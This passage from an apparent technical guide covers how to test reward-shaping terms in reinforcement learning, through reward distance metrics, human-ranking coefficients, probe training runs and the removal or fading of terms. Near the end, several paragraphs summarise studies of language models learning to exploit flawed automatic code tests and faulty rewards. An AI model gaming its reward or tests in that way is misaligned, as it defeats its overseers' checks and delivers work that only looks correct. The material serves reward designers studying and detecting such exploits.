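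DARD has no bound on regret. It also works badly when all the actions available from a state earn nearly the same reward, because small errors in the reward then dominate the comparison. Wulfe and colleagues give the example of a robot with short time steps and a reward based on distance to the goal. Many shaping terms are also based on distance to the goal.

### Counting rewards that add up

EPIC and DARD compare rewards move by move, so they ignore how often the agent can collect each one. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, include this accumulation in the standard form. STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances. The main version starts from a fixed policy π, such as choosing actions at random, and calculates

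C(R)(s, a) = E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′) − V(s)],

where V(s) is the return that π earns from state s under R. This is how much better action a is than what π does on average. A potential-based term changes none of these differences. Nor does shifting reward between equally likely outcomes of an action, which EPIC would count as a real change. STARC then divides each standardized reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the results.

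STARC's guarantee covers all policies, not only the best ones. If reward R₂ rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁, the loss under R₁ from switching to π₂ satisfies

G₁(π₁) − G₁(π₂) ≤ U(max G₁ − min G₁)d,

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant for the environment. There is also a lower bound: a large distance guarantees that some such switch is costly. That switch need not involve the best policy. The corridor bonus of 0.2 leaves the best policy unchanged but reorders some worse ones, so its STARC distance is above zero.

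Skalse and colleagues tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, which were small enough to calculate everything exactly. The correlation with actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. In a continuous robot-arm task, they had to estimate V and the distance from samples. There, a reward that differed from the original only by a potential-based term had an estimated distance of 0.90 instead of 0. They suggest that the cause is noise, which can only increase the estimate. The exact opposite of the original reward had an estimated distance of 1.71, close to the maximum of 2.

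The ranking of the rewards was still correct, so a designer can add a random potential-based term to the task reward as a control and estimate the new reward's distance in the same way. If a real shaping term scores no higher than the control, the designer can't distinguish it from a harmless one, at least on that sample. The drawback is that the program has to learn a value function for every reward, which Nyanhongo and colleagues consider self-defeating in a method meant to avoid training.

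### A small distance with the wrong best policy

Suppose a corridor has cells 0 to 99 and a goal at cell 100. Reaching the goal earns 1, and γ = 0.99. A shaping term adds 0.02 each time the agent pushes against the wall in cell 0, and nothing anywhere else. Pushing forever gives a discounted return of 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2, so the best policy under the shaped reward turns back from every cell up to 83 and never reaches the goal from there.

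Suppose the sample contains each of the 200 possible moves equally often, including the push against the wall. The task reward and the shaped reward differ on only one move, by 0.02. Their correlation is 0.9998 and the EPIC distance is about 0.01. EPIC's regret bound still holds, but it is uninformative because it is above 200 and the agent can't lose more than 1. STARC with a random policy gives 0.15 on its scale of 0 to 2, equivalent to 0.075 on EPIC's. This is more than seven times the EPIC distance because the value function adds up the repeated pushes, but it is still small enough that a designer could easily accept the shaped reward.

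The largest leftover from the potential fit is more informative here than any average. It is about 0.02 and occurs on the move that causes the problem. For a leftover of that size, the regret bound of 2ε/(1 − γ) allows a loss of up to 4. The designer should therefore sort the sampled moves by leftover and examine those with the largest values.

### Agreement with human rankings

All these distances assume that the task reward is right. When nobody has agreed on one, the designer can compare the shaped reward with people's judgments instead. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, extends the hand-made comparison of two trajectories to a whole set:

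σ = (P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The result runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

The paper's example compares four outcomes for a car, which can arrive (return 10), stay parked (0), crash (−50), or take a gamble with a 90 percent chance of arriving and a 10 percent chance of crashing (4 on average). People prefer staying parked to the gamble, but the reward ranks the gamble higher. People and the reward agree on the other five pairs, so σ = (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The designer should read the list of misranked pairs as well as the score, because a reward with this fairly high score would still send the car on trips that end in a crash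 one time in ten.

Potential-based terms leave the score unchanged only if the trajectories in each pair have the same starting state, or the same distribution of starting states. In the five-cell corridor, walking to the goal returns 1 from cell 3 and 0.729 from cell 0. Adding the potential-based term changes these returns to 0.25 and 0.729, which reverses their order even though the term is harmless. The proof also assumes that trajectories are infinitely long. If a clip stops partway through an episode, its return still includes the potential of its last state, which can also reverse the order.

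In the paper's user study, participants used a ranking of 12 trajectories to choose between pairs of rewards for the hungry-and-thirsty grid game. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65 percent of the time without the coefficient and 93 percent with it. The ranking came from the game's true score, so the study shows that the coefficient helps people apply an accurate ranking, but it did not test inconsistent human rankings.

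The lunar-lander study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* set a harder task, because participants had to tune eight weights themselves. All 11 saw the return of every trajectory, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on rewards from those six landed on the pad 63 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for agents trained on rewards from the other five. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups are tiny. The spread reported for the group of five is consistent with one reward whose agents always landed on the pad and four whose agents never did.

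The same paper turns the coefficient into a training objective, Soft-TAC, for learning the weights from human preferences. With the learned rewards, the lander landed successfully 70 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent with its standard reward. Soft-TAC largely ignores pairs where its ranking strongly contradicts the human preference, on the grounds that these are often human errors. This helps with noisy data, but an exploit could also produce such a pair, so someone should check these pairs before dismissing them.

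### States the sample never visits

None of these estimates can detect an exploit in a part of the environment that the sample misses. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to demonstrate this. The task is to steer a point around a wall to a goal. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They compared Mirage and four learned rewards with the true one, using moves from a random policy, an expert, and a policy that switched between the two.

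| Reward | EPIC distance, random | EPIC distance, expert | EPIC distance, mixed | Return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
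| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

Training on the true reward gave a return of −5.2. EPIC separated the good from the bad among the four learned rewards, whichever sample it used. But on random or expert moves, Mirage had a smaller EPIC distance from the true reward than any of the four, even though it trained one of the worst policies. The expert's moves were the most misleading because an expert has no reason to go near the spot where Mirage is wrong. The mixed policy exposed the error because its expert moves took it around the wall and its random moves then took it off the direct route.

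A mixed sample can still miss an exploit. In the corridor where every left move sends the agent back to the start, 100,000 random moves have only about a 1 in 20 chance of including an exploit in cell 20. If the sample misses it, the fitted potential and all three distances are exactly what they would be without the exploit.

Human rankings have the same gap, since people can't mark down behaviour that is missing from the trajectories they rank. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* recommends ranking trajectories that look clearly different, and its own trajectories came from agents partly trained on different rewards. Scores from 12 trajectories correlated strongly with scores from 1,200, but the test used a 4 × 4 grid, where a dozen trajectories can cover most of what an agent might do.

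According to EPIC's bound, the moves that matter most are those made by the best policy for the task and those made by the best policy under the shaped reward. A designer can often get the first set from a demonstration. The second set would reveal an exploit, and the practical way to find those moves is to train an agent on the shaped reward and watch what it does.

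## Training runs as tests

A probe run is a short training run meant to test the reward, not to produce a usable agent. It can reveal exploits that nobody thought to script and that a sample of recorded moves would miss. It also shows whether an agent can learn from the reward at all, which no calculation can show. However, the outcome also depends on the learning algorithm, its settings and chance, so a single run is hard to interpret without other runs to compare it with.

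### Three arms

The designer trains one group of agents, or arm, on the task reward, a second on the shaped reward, and a third on the shaping terms alone. Everything else stays the same, including the number of training steps and the set of random seeds, which determine the chance events in each run. The designer then evaluates all three arms on the task reward alone.

This evaluation needs task return as well as success rate. In the earlier example with two routes to the goal, an agent that takes the long route to collect the checkpoint bonus still succeeds every time, but its task return is 0.590 instead of 0.729.

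The arm with shaping terms alone is meant to find exploits. In the five-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, an agent that gets only the one-sided bonus should pace between cells 3 and 2, however small the bonus is. The pacing should therefore appear even at b = 0.2, where an agent with the full shaped reward should still finish. The designer can then compare the shaped returns for pacing (1.23) and finishing (1.42) to see how narrow the margin is.

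Used alone, as in this arm, a potential-based term gives every policy the same return, so the agent has nothing to learn in the long run and may wander. If agents still settle on the same exploit across seeds, the designer should check the code for a missing γ or a terminal state with a nonzero potential.

| Task reward only | Shaped reward | Shaping terms only | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
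| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds or wanders | The term helps |
| Fails | Succeeds | Exploits the term | The term helps as long as the task reward outweighs the exploit |
| Either | Fails with a high shaped return | Shows the same exploit | The term makes an exploit worthwhile |
| Succeeds | Succeeds later or by a worse route | Any | The term slows learning or has changed the best policy |
| Succeeds | Succeeds equally fast | Any | The term is unnecessary |
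| Fails | Fails with a low shaped return | Any | Inconclusive, since the term may be too weak or the run too short |

When the agents trained with the shaped reward fail, either the reward or the learning algorithm could be at fault. To find out which, the designer can calculate the discounted shaped return of a successful episode from any arm or from a demonstration. If the failing agent earns a higher shaped return from the same starting state, the reward is at fault and longer training won't help. If it earns a lower one, the agent has failed to learn a policy with a higher return under its own reward.

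Three seeds per arm are too few. If a term traps 30 percent of runs, the chance that none are trapped is about a third with three runs and about 3 percent with ten. With three runs per arm, an exact permutation test, which counts the relabellings of the runs that separate the arms at least as widely as the actual labels do, also can't produce a two-sided p-value below 0.1.

For each arm, the program should record how often episodes end in success, a timeout or a harmful outcome such as a crash, along with the average shaping total for each kind of ending. It should also record how often the agent revisits a state. Many policies choose some actions at random, which can hide a loop, so it helps to also test a version of each agent that always takes its most likely action. Khabibullaev and Dandekar did this with agents trained on the task reward alone to cross a grid with a line of lava. The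 ordinary policy timed out in 22 percent of episodes. The version without randomness timed out in 38 percent, and all of those timeouts were loops.

Bahrpeyma gives another reason to log the shaping term and the task reward separately. Many training programs rescale the total reward as they go, which can change the size of the shaping term relative to the task reward. Bahrpeyma also recommends testing with deliberately faulty shaping signals. If the problem doesn't show up in the logs for a term that the designer knows is bad, then finding no problem with the real term is weak evidence that it is sound.

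### A warning rule and its false alarms

A designer who tests many rewards may want a program to read the logs. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* tested simple rules for this. A language model wrote a shaping term for a task, and an agent trained on it for a probe run of 500 episodes. A program checked the results and sent any warnings to the language model, which rewrote the term. After up to three rounds, a new agent trained on the final version for 3,000 episodes. Most tasks came from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. All agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that changes the policy in small steps.

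The main rule flags a possible exploit when the mean shaped reward is above 0.5 and the success rate is below 0.2. Success in MiniGrid is worth at most 1, so a success rate below 0.2 contributes less than 0.2 to the mean reward per episode, and shaping must supply more than 0.3. Another rule flags the shaping as possibly too weak when both numbers are below 0.1.

The main rule is meant to catch terms like one generated for DoorKey-8×8, a task in which the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. The term added 0.02 to the reward for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles, succeeding only about 5 percent of the time. Twenty-five forward steps are enough to reach the 0.5 threshold. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, walking forward forever would be worth up to 2, twice as much as the goal, so a calculation could have exposed this term before training.

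Revision appeared to help a great deal on some tasks. On DoorKey-8×8, agents succeeded 2.3 percent of the time with the task reward alone, 58.3 percent with the language model's first attempt and 97.6 percent with the revised term. On KeyCorridor, another task with several stages, the figures were 11.7, 31.2 and 86.7 percent. But on LavaGap, where the agent has to get past lava, agents succeeded 64.4 percent of the time with the task reward alone, 38.2 percent with the first attempt and 54.4 percent with the revised term. Without the runs that used only the task reward, the revision would have looked like a success on LavaGap too.

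It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the warnings, because the language model also received a fixed list of common mistakes in every round of revision. With this list and the raw results but no warnings, success was 87.6 percent on DoorKey-8×8 and 70.7 percent on KeyCorridor, and the differences from the full system could be due to chance. With neither the warnings nor the list, success fell to 68.6 and 11.5 percent. In a stricter experiment, the first attempt had the same guidance as the revisions, and none of the six comparisons across three language models and two tasks showed a statistically significant gain from revising.

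The exploit rule can also give false alarms. An agent that is learning properly may collect the rewards for finding the key and opening the door long before it can reach the goal. When the researchers switched off the exploit warning on KeyCorridor, success rose from 71 to 100 percent, and they suggest that the warning had been causing unnecessary rewrites. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. With the same three seeds per condition, switching off a rule for stalled learning lowered success from 71 to 18 percent, even though that rule applies only after 1,000 episodes and so could not have fired in a 500-episode probe. The 53-point drop must have had some other cause, and the 29-point rise may have too.

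The same problem affects the study's tests of its thresholds and probe length. Each cell below gives the success rates, in percent, after full training for the three settings, in order.

| Setting varied | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Reward threshold: 0.3, 0.5, 1.0 | 80, 94, 99 | 74, 53, 48 |
| Success threshold: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 90, 95, 86 | 47, 35, 32 |
| Probe length: 300, 500, 800 episodes | 67, 100, 98 | 49, 40, 100 |

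Raising the reward threshold seems to help on one task and hurt on the other. The longest probe did much better than the others on KeyCorridor, which makes sense because it takes longer to tell whether an agent is making progress on a hard task. But each figure comes from at most five seeds, and the default settings gave KeyCorridor results from 35 to 87 percent in different parts of the study. This makes 0.5 and 0.2 a poor basis for rejecting a reward automatically, and a warning is better used as a reason to watch some episodes.

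The rule failed on two locomotion tasks, HalfCheetah and Hopper, in which simulated robots earn reward continuously for moving forward and there is no point at which they succeed. The program recorded a success rate of zero and a mean reward of about 2,000, so it warned of an exploit after every probe, and the language model removed shaping that had been working. The researchers replaced the rule with one that compares the two halves of a probe and warns if the return falls by more than 10 percent or hardly changes. The new rule stopped the false alarms but did not reliably improve the final agents.

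Hopper also shows why every arm needs the same training budget. The original revision process used 1,600 episodes, including its probe runs, and reached a return of 525. The robot's standard reward gave a return of 453 after 1,000 episodes and 882 after 1,600, so revision looks useful against the shorter run but not at an equal budget.

### The same best policy, but different learning

A potential-based term can pass every check on the best policy and still make learning worse. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured such effects in 160 PPO runs, with their main comparisons and statistical tests fixed in advance. Both tasks use a 9 × 9 grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with one opening separates them. In LavaCrossing, the barrier is a line of lava, also with one opening, and stepping into the lava ends the episode with no task reward. The agent sees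 only a 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 patch of the grid.

The potential is minus the distance to the goal, scaled to equal −1 at the start. One version uses the straight-line distance and another uses the length of the shortest path around the obstacles. For comparison, some agents got a bonus for reducing the straight-line distance, with no penalty for increasing it. The table gives the average success rate, from 0 to 1, over all of training, with ten runs per cell.

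| Reward | SimpleCrossing, 7×7 view | SimpleCrossing, 5×5 view | LavaCrossing, 7×7 view | LavaCrossing, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| One-sided bonus | 0.00 | – | 0.00 | – |

The one-sided bonus failed in all 20 runs, although it used the same distances as the straight-line potential. Unlike the potential, the bonus has positive cycles. In episodes that ran out of time, the agent collected between 11.0 and 11.5 in bonuses before discounting, compared with at most 2.5 in shaping under the straight-line potential.

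The shortest-path potential helped on LavaCrossing. With the task reward alone and the larger view, agents soon learned to avoid the lava, but in 88 percent of the episodes that timed out, they never got past it. They couldn't find the opening, which the shortest path goes through. The improvement over the task reward is barely significant with the larger view (p = 0.0499) and clearer with the smaller one (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential, which ignores the barrier, made no detectable difference.

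On SimpleCrossing, the agents learned so well from the task reward that shaping had little to add. With the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed them down (p = 0.002). It did so without giving them a reason to prefer a worse policy. (The invariance theorem concerns policies that depend on the whole state, but the cancellation behind it works along every trajectory, whatever the agent can see. Here the time limit leaves a remainder that can change the gap between two policies' returns by about 0.08 at most, as long as the potential stays between −1 and 0.)

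### A reward for dying

The straight-line potential also increased the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 training steps. With the 7 × 7 view, the share rose from 0.225 with the task reward alone to 0.533, and with the 5 × 5 view it rose from 0.187 to 0.582. The shortest-path potential raised it less, to 0.289 with the 7 × 7 view and 0.430 with the 5 × 5 view.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar identify the cause as the rule that terminal states have zero potential. When every other potential is negative, entering a terminal state, whether lava or the goal, gives a positive shaping reward of γ × 0 − Φ(s) = −Φ(s). Halfway along the route, the straight-line potential gives about 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most 0.12 for a step towards the goal.

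This doesn't change the best policy. For example, if the corridor has potentials of −1, −0.75, −0.5, −0.25 and 0, with a pit beside cell 2 and γ = 0.9, falling into the pit gives a shaping reward of 0.5. Stepping right gives 0.9 × (−0.25) + 0.5 = 0.275, and the next step, into the goal, gives 0.25. With discounting, these two steps also total 0.275 + 0.225 = 0.5. Since the shaping is equal, the difference in task reward makes the goal the better choice. But an agent that has never reached the goal has received only 0.5 for the pit and 0.275 for the step right.

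Lowering the potential beside the lava didn't help. The early death rate with the larger view was 0.563, slightly higher than without the change. The agent gets a penalty for approaching the lava, but its reward for then stepping into the lava rises by a corresponding amount. The opening is also next to lava, so the lower potential discourages the agent from taking the only way across.

With the larger view, agents with the one-sided bonus had the lowest early death rate, 0.077, but none of them learned the task. An agent that paces back and forth at a safe distance doesn't die, so death rates can be interpreted only alongside success rates and timeouts.

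Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, distinguish whether training ends at the right policy from whether the agent learns faster. They prove that potentials scored by a language model leave the best policy unchanged, and conclude that a poor potential "can only slow learning". This is correct about the end point, but it understates the possible harm during training, when a real robot could also damage itself more than twice as often.

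### Loops without an explanation

On SimpleCrossing with the 5 × 5 view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential still had not learned the task by the end of the run, at 3 million steps. They went in loops, and nearly every episode timed out. All ten agents trained on the task reward alone learned the task.

The most obvious possible cause was (γ − 1)Φ(s′), the small reward that a negative potential gives on every step, even for waiting. It can't change the best policy, but it can matter more in PPO, which updates the policy from stretches of experience much shorter than an episode. The logs were consistent with this explanation. In the failed runs, episodes that timed out collected an undiscounted total of 2.51 to 2.77, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 for episodes that reached the goal.

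Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the explanation by adding 1 to the potential of every non-terminal state, which turns the reward for waiting into a small penalty. Two of ten new runs still never learned. In the other eight, episodes that timed out now received less shaping reward than successful ones, as intended, but the agents looped about as often as before, so the reward for waiting can't be the whole explanation.

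The researchers suggest two other possible causes, which they haven't tested. One is that the part of PPO that estimates future reward has to account for a potential that depends on the agent's position, which a small view may not reveal. The other is that the program rescaled rewards during training. The shift experiment is weaker evidence than their main comparisons because they planned it after seeing the loops and made only ten runs. It still shows the value of changing the suspected cause and training again, since the logs alone would have supported the wrong diagnosis.

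### Shifting the potential

Adding a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state changes neither the best policy nor how the potential ranks those states. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the constant can nevertheless determine whether an agent learns in the time available. They build on Wiewiora's 2003 proof that shaping with a fixed potential Φ has the same effect on learning as adding Φ to the agent's initial estimates of its return.

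Consider Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps an estimate of the return from each action in each state. Suppose every estimate starts at Q₀. The first time the agent tries an action and receives a shaped reward r′, the algorithm moves the estimate towards r′ + γQ₀. The estimate therefore rises only if

r′ > (1 − γ)Q₀.

Ideally, the reward exceeds this threshold for every step to a higher potential and for no other step. In the corridor with γ = 0.9 and Q₀ = 2, the threshold is 0.2. Stepping right from cell 2 earns 0.175 under the original potential-based term, so the first time the agent makes this good move, its estimate for the move falls, and it will prefer to step left next time. Subtracting 2 from every non-terminal potential adds 0.2 to each reward except on the final move. The step right then earns 0.375, while every step left earns 0.2 or less.

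Müller and Kudenko tested this in a grid where the potential was a perfect guide to the goal. They combined three starting values for the estimates with different shifts. When only the goal gave a reward, agents learned the best route within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched the starting values.

The right shift can be large when every step is penalized. For example, with a task reward of −1 per step, γ = 0.95 and initial estimates of zero, it lowers each non-terminal potential by 20. The last move of an episode then earns an extra reward of 20, wherever the episode ends. Because the researchers also set the potential to zero at the time limit, some runs got stuck returning to a place where an earlier episode had timed out. Other runs with the same shift learned very quickly.

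Shifts also mattered for agents that used neural networks. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill, and the agent receives a reward of −1 at each step. The agent solved the task reliably with only two of the shifts tested, and the better of the two cancelled that penalty.

Shifting can't fix every problem with small steps. With a positive potential, an improvement smaller than (1 − γ)Φ(s)/γ earns a negative shaping reward. For example, at γ = 0.99, a robot that improves from a potential of 0.9 to 0.905 gets 0.99 × 0.905 − 0.9, or about −0.004, even though it moved in the right direction. Müller and Kudenko use potentials that grow exponentially, so that the smallest improvement that earns a positive reward is the same in every state.

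Bahrpeyma recommends tuning both the shift and the scale of a potential. If a potential-based term fails in a probe run, the designer should try another shift before concluding that the potential ranks states incorrectly.

### Does a clean probe run clear the term?

A probe run tests a reward with one kind of agent for a limited time. A stronger agent, or the same agent after more training, may find an exploit that the probe missed.

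In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty rewards in four environments, including traffic control and epidemic management. The faulty rewards replaced the true reward, whereas shaping terms are added to it, but an agent can exploit both in the same way. For five of the nine, larger neural networks led to worse performance on the true reward, and for four of those five the drop was abrupt.

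In one case, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The reward was the average speed of all the cars, but it should have been based on their average journey time. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped on the slip road and stayed there. This raised the average speed by keeping the motorway moving, but the stopped car never completed its journey. A test run with a small network would not have revealed this flaw in the reward.

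Comparing the faulty and true rewards early in training would not have helped much either. Less than 1 percent of the way through, the two were positively correlated in most cases, including some where the agent later exploited the difference. In the video game Riverraid, longer training was enough to make the true reward fall after both rewards had risen together. However, four of the nine faulty rewards caused no harm as networks grew, so a stronger agent does not always find something to exploit.

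In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight language models learned to exploit a faulty reward during reinforcement learning. Models that had not learned to do so began exploiting the reward within 100 steps of reinforcement learning when they were first trained on examples contaminated with the exploit. Two of the larger ones reached peak rates of 80 to 90 percent, while some smaller ones stayed below 20 percent. A clean result for one model therefore doesn't carry over to a model of a different size, or even to the same model after different prior training.

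A model's ability to exploit the reward can also grow while its behaviour still looks clean. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) trained models to write code and rewarded them for passing a flawed automatic test. Before the models regularly exploited the test, they got better first at judging whether their code was correct, then at predicting whether the test would accept it, and then at reasoning about exploits. A probe that stopped at that point and counted only exploits would have missed these changes.

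*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on timing. It recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes, and noted the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts used one. Models that exploited loopholes more often before training didn't necessarily reach this point sooner. The timing varied between repeats of the same run, and also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts at each one.

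Small runs were still useful for predicting larger ones. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict when exploits would take over in a model with 4 billion. Its typical error was 11.3 percent, compared with 23.5 percent when five real runs of the larger model were used to predict five others. But the simulator learns from runs in which a program has already labelled the exploits, so it can estimate when a known exploit will take over but can't rule out an unknown one.

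To test a shaping term, the designer should therefore repeat the shaped arm with the largest network and longest training run they can manage. They should also repeat the arm with shaping terms alone at that size, because a larger agent may be able to carry out an exploit that a small one couldn't. During the final training run, the designer should keep the same logs as in the probes and save copies of the agent along the way. If an exploit appears late, an earlier copy may still do the task properly.

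## What remains after the term is removed

A designer may plan to drop a shaping term once the agent can do the task, and expect the agent to correct any bad habits by itself. The removal test checks whether it does.

### The removal test

The designer trains one group of agents on the task reward throughout and starts a second group on the shaped reward. Partway through training, the designer saves each agent in the second group and makes two copies, one that continues on the shaped reward and one that continues on the task reward alone. Both copies start from the same saved agent, so a consistent difference between them across seeds comes from removing the shaping term.

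After the switch, the designer should record the task return at regular intervals and count how often the agent shows the habit that the term might have taught, such as backward steps per episode in the corridor. Knox and colleagues warn that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance an agent can reach, so the level at which each arm settles matters more than which arm is ahead at the switch.

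A reasonable minimum wait after removing the term is the time the arm with the task reward alone took to level off. If the agent hasn't caught up with that arm by then, removing the term was worse than starting again with a new agent. If the agent's return falls after the switch and stays low while the copy that kept the term still performs well, the agent still depends on the term. Something similar happened in Montezuma's Revenge, where agents' performance declined as their exploration bonus faded, and the agents never recovered.

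### Potential-based shaping as a set of starting values

For one family of algorithms, theory predicts exactly what a potential-based term leaves behind. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two Q-learning agents and proves them equivalent, a result that Müller and Kudenko build on. The first agent starts with estimates Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping term. The second starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s) and receives no shaping.

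Q-learning corrects an estimate in proportion to its error, which is the reward plus γ times the best estimate in the next state, minus the current estimate. On a first move from s to s′, the shaped agent's error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q₀(s′, a′) − Q₀(s, a).

The second agent's error is

r + γ max[Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s)].

Φ(s′) is the same for every action in s′, so it can move outside the maximum, and the two errors are equal. Both agents therefore change their estimates by the same amount, and the estimates still differ by Φ(s). The same argument applies to every later move.

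Since the two agents' estimates differ by the same amount for every action in a state, the agents choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as their choices depend only on the gaps between the actions' estimates. This holds for agents that always take the action with the highest estimate, agents that sometimes pick at random instead, and agents that use the softmax rule. Wiewiora extends the result to Sarsa and other algorithms that learn from temporal-difference errors. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that it holds for neural networks.

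Starting values can greatly affect how long Q-learning takes to find a goal. According to Wiewiora, in deterministic environments this time grows polynomially with the number of states and actions if the initial estimates are too high, but can grow exponentially if they are too low.

### Switching the term off in the corridor

The equivalence also gives the right way to remove the term. A shaped agent's estimates in state s are lower than its unshaped counterpart's by Φ(s), so adding Φ(s) to every stored value in that state converts the shaped agent into the unshaped one. If the designer switches the term off without this correction, the estimates are too low, by different amounts in different states.

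Suppose the corridor agent has learned the exact shaped values calculated earlier, which in cell 2 are 0.400 for right and 0.229 for left. The designer then switches the term off, and the agent steps right from cell 2. The stored value of cell 3 is still 0.25, so with a learning rate of 1 the new estimate for right is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, slightly below the estimate for left. The table shows all four cells after one walk to the goal.

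| Cell | At the switch: right, left | One episode later: right, left | If Φ(s) is added first: right, left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.729, 0.656 | 0.504, 0.656 | 0.729, 0.656 |
| 1 | 0.560, 0.406 | 0.360, 0.406 | 0.810, 0.656 |
| 2 | 0.400, 0.229 | 0.225, 0.229 | 0.900, 0.729 |
| 3 | 0.250, 0.060 | 1.000, 0.060 | 1.000, 0.810 |

The agent makes no wrong moves in the first episode, because each update comes after the move it affects. But by the end of that episode it prefers left in three of the four cells, and it starts the next one by moving into the wall three times. A learning rate of 0.1 only delays the problem, and left overtakes right in cell 0 after four episodes. If the designer first adds Φ(s) to the stored values, they are correct for the task reward and further training doesn't change them.

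The damage is temporary as long as the agent keeps trying every action. If a program updates all eight state-action pairs together, right is best in every cell again after four rounds. The same procedure takes nine rounds to correct an agent that learned to pace from a one-sided bonus of 0.3, because its estimates include many future bonuses that it will no longer receive.

### Fading the term out

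Reducing a term's weight gradually, often called annealing, makes each disturbance smaller. Suppose the designer cuts the weight of the corridor's potential-based term in ten equal steps, with four episodes between cuts. After each cut, the estimate for moving right in cell 0 dips to about 0.674. This is still above the 0.656 for moving left, so the agent never turns back. Correcting the stored values works here too. When the weight falls from w to w′, the designer adds (w − w′)Φ(s) to the stored values for state s.

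Multiplying the whole term by a weight that falls during an episode breaks the cancellation, like any mistimed change in the potential, and leaves the agent a small extra reward. Bahrpeyma gives the form that avoids this:

γw_{t+1}Φ(s′) − w_tΦ(s).

Changing the weight only between episodes also avoids the leftover. If the weight fades over a million moves, the leftover is about a millionth of the potential per move, which is unlikely to matter.

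*PhysEDA* (2026), a system for designing circuits, multiplies its whole shaping term by a weight that follows a cosine curve from 1 to 0 over 200 passes of training. The researchers preferred this curve to a straight line because it stays high early and ends gradually. The weight is still about 85 percent of its starting value a quarter of the way through training, and 2 percent when a tenth of training is left. In a shorter run of 100 passes, where the guidance adjusted the agent's action preferences rather than its reward, the schedule did no better than a small constant weight.

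When a shaping term changes the best policy, the important quantity is how much training remains after the term becomes too weak to change it. In the corridor, the one-sided bonus makes pacing the best policy until b falls below about 0.268. If the bonus fades linearly from 0.3 to 0, finishing becomes best after 11 percent of the fade. If it starts at 3, pacing remains best for the first 91 percent, so an agent tested soon after the fade would have little time to recover.

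The schedule can depend on how often the agent has tried each action instead of on training time. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (2022) divides the guidance for each action by the square root of the number of times the agent has tried it in that state. After 100 tries, a tenth of the guidance is left, while an untried action keeps all of it. In simulations with misleading guidance, agents that received it at full strength got stuck, and agents that received the fading version reached the best policy.

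A designer can also limit which behaviour a fading bonus can reinforce. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) trains language models on problems with checkable answers. A correct answer receives a reward of 1, plus a bonus if it resembles what the model produces when shown expert examples. The bonus falls steadily from 1 to 0 during training. Wrong answers receive nothing, so the bonus can affect which correct answers the model tends to give but can't reward a wrong one.

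None of this evidence compares gradual with sudden removal. The simulations in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* compare fading a term with keeping it, and it is much easier to improve on keeping a term than on removing it suddenly. A designer for whom the choice matters would need to test both kinds of removal. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) notes a limit that applies to both. Once its bonus has faded to zero, any fixed policy has the same shaped return as task return, but this "does not undo earlier shaped updates".

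### Why a habit can outlast its reward

The corridor agent recovers because it keeps updating every action, which trained agents often stop doing. In the earlier example with two routes, the long route is worth 0.590 without its bonus and the short one 0.729. If the agent rarely tried the short route and estimates its value at 0.5, the long route still looks better after the bonus is removed. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will then never try the short route and correct its estimate.

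Many training programs also reduce random exploration over time, so an agent may explore much less after the term is removed than a new agent would. An agent that picks randomly between two actions 10 percent of the time starts down the short route about once in 20 episodes. At 0.1 percent, it does so about once in 2,000. The minimum wait should be longer for such an agent, or the designer should raise exploration again after removing the term.

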